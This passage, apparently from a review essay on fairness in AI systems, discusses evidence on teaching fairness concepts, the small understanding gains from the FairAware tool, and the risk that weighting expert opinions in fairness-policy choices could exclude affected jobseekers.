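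The evidence on teaching is thin. Nahar and colleagues' students had 160 minutes of lectures and an 80-minute lab on explanation before they began, but most of it covered technical methods. Their failure shows that this kind of course isn't enough, but a course taught jointly with nurses might still work. The man who had never heard of fairness gave a reasonable account of it by the end of his interview with Boufaied and colleagues, though the interviewer had guided him. Working together can be hard even for people who support it. One expert interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* described collaboration between legal and design researchers as "painful".

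### Involving the people affected

Human resources experts and a jobseeker helped design FairAware, but their help didn't make it easy to understand. After participants used it for about 17 minutes, their median score on the test of understanding rose from 40% to 43%. The gain was statistically significant but small, and some of it may have come from taking the same test twice. Longer use might help more.

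Verheyden and colleagues suggest building short quizzes into such tools so that the software can correct a misunderstanding as soon as it appears. They also suggest that groups choosing a fairness policy give more weight to the opinions of people who understand the measures, but they tested neither idea.

The quizzes seem worth trying, but the weighting could silence the people participation is meant to include. In Saha and colleagues' second survey, people with less education scored lower, and they may also be more exposed to harm from these systems. A jobseeker who spent five years caring for her father might fail a quiz on false negative rates and still know better than anyone else involved why a gap in her work history shouldn't count against her.
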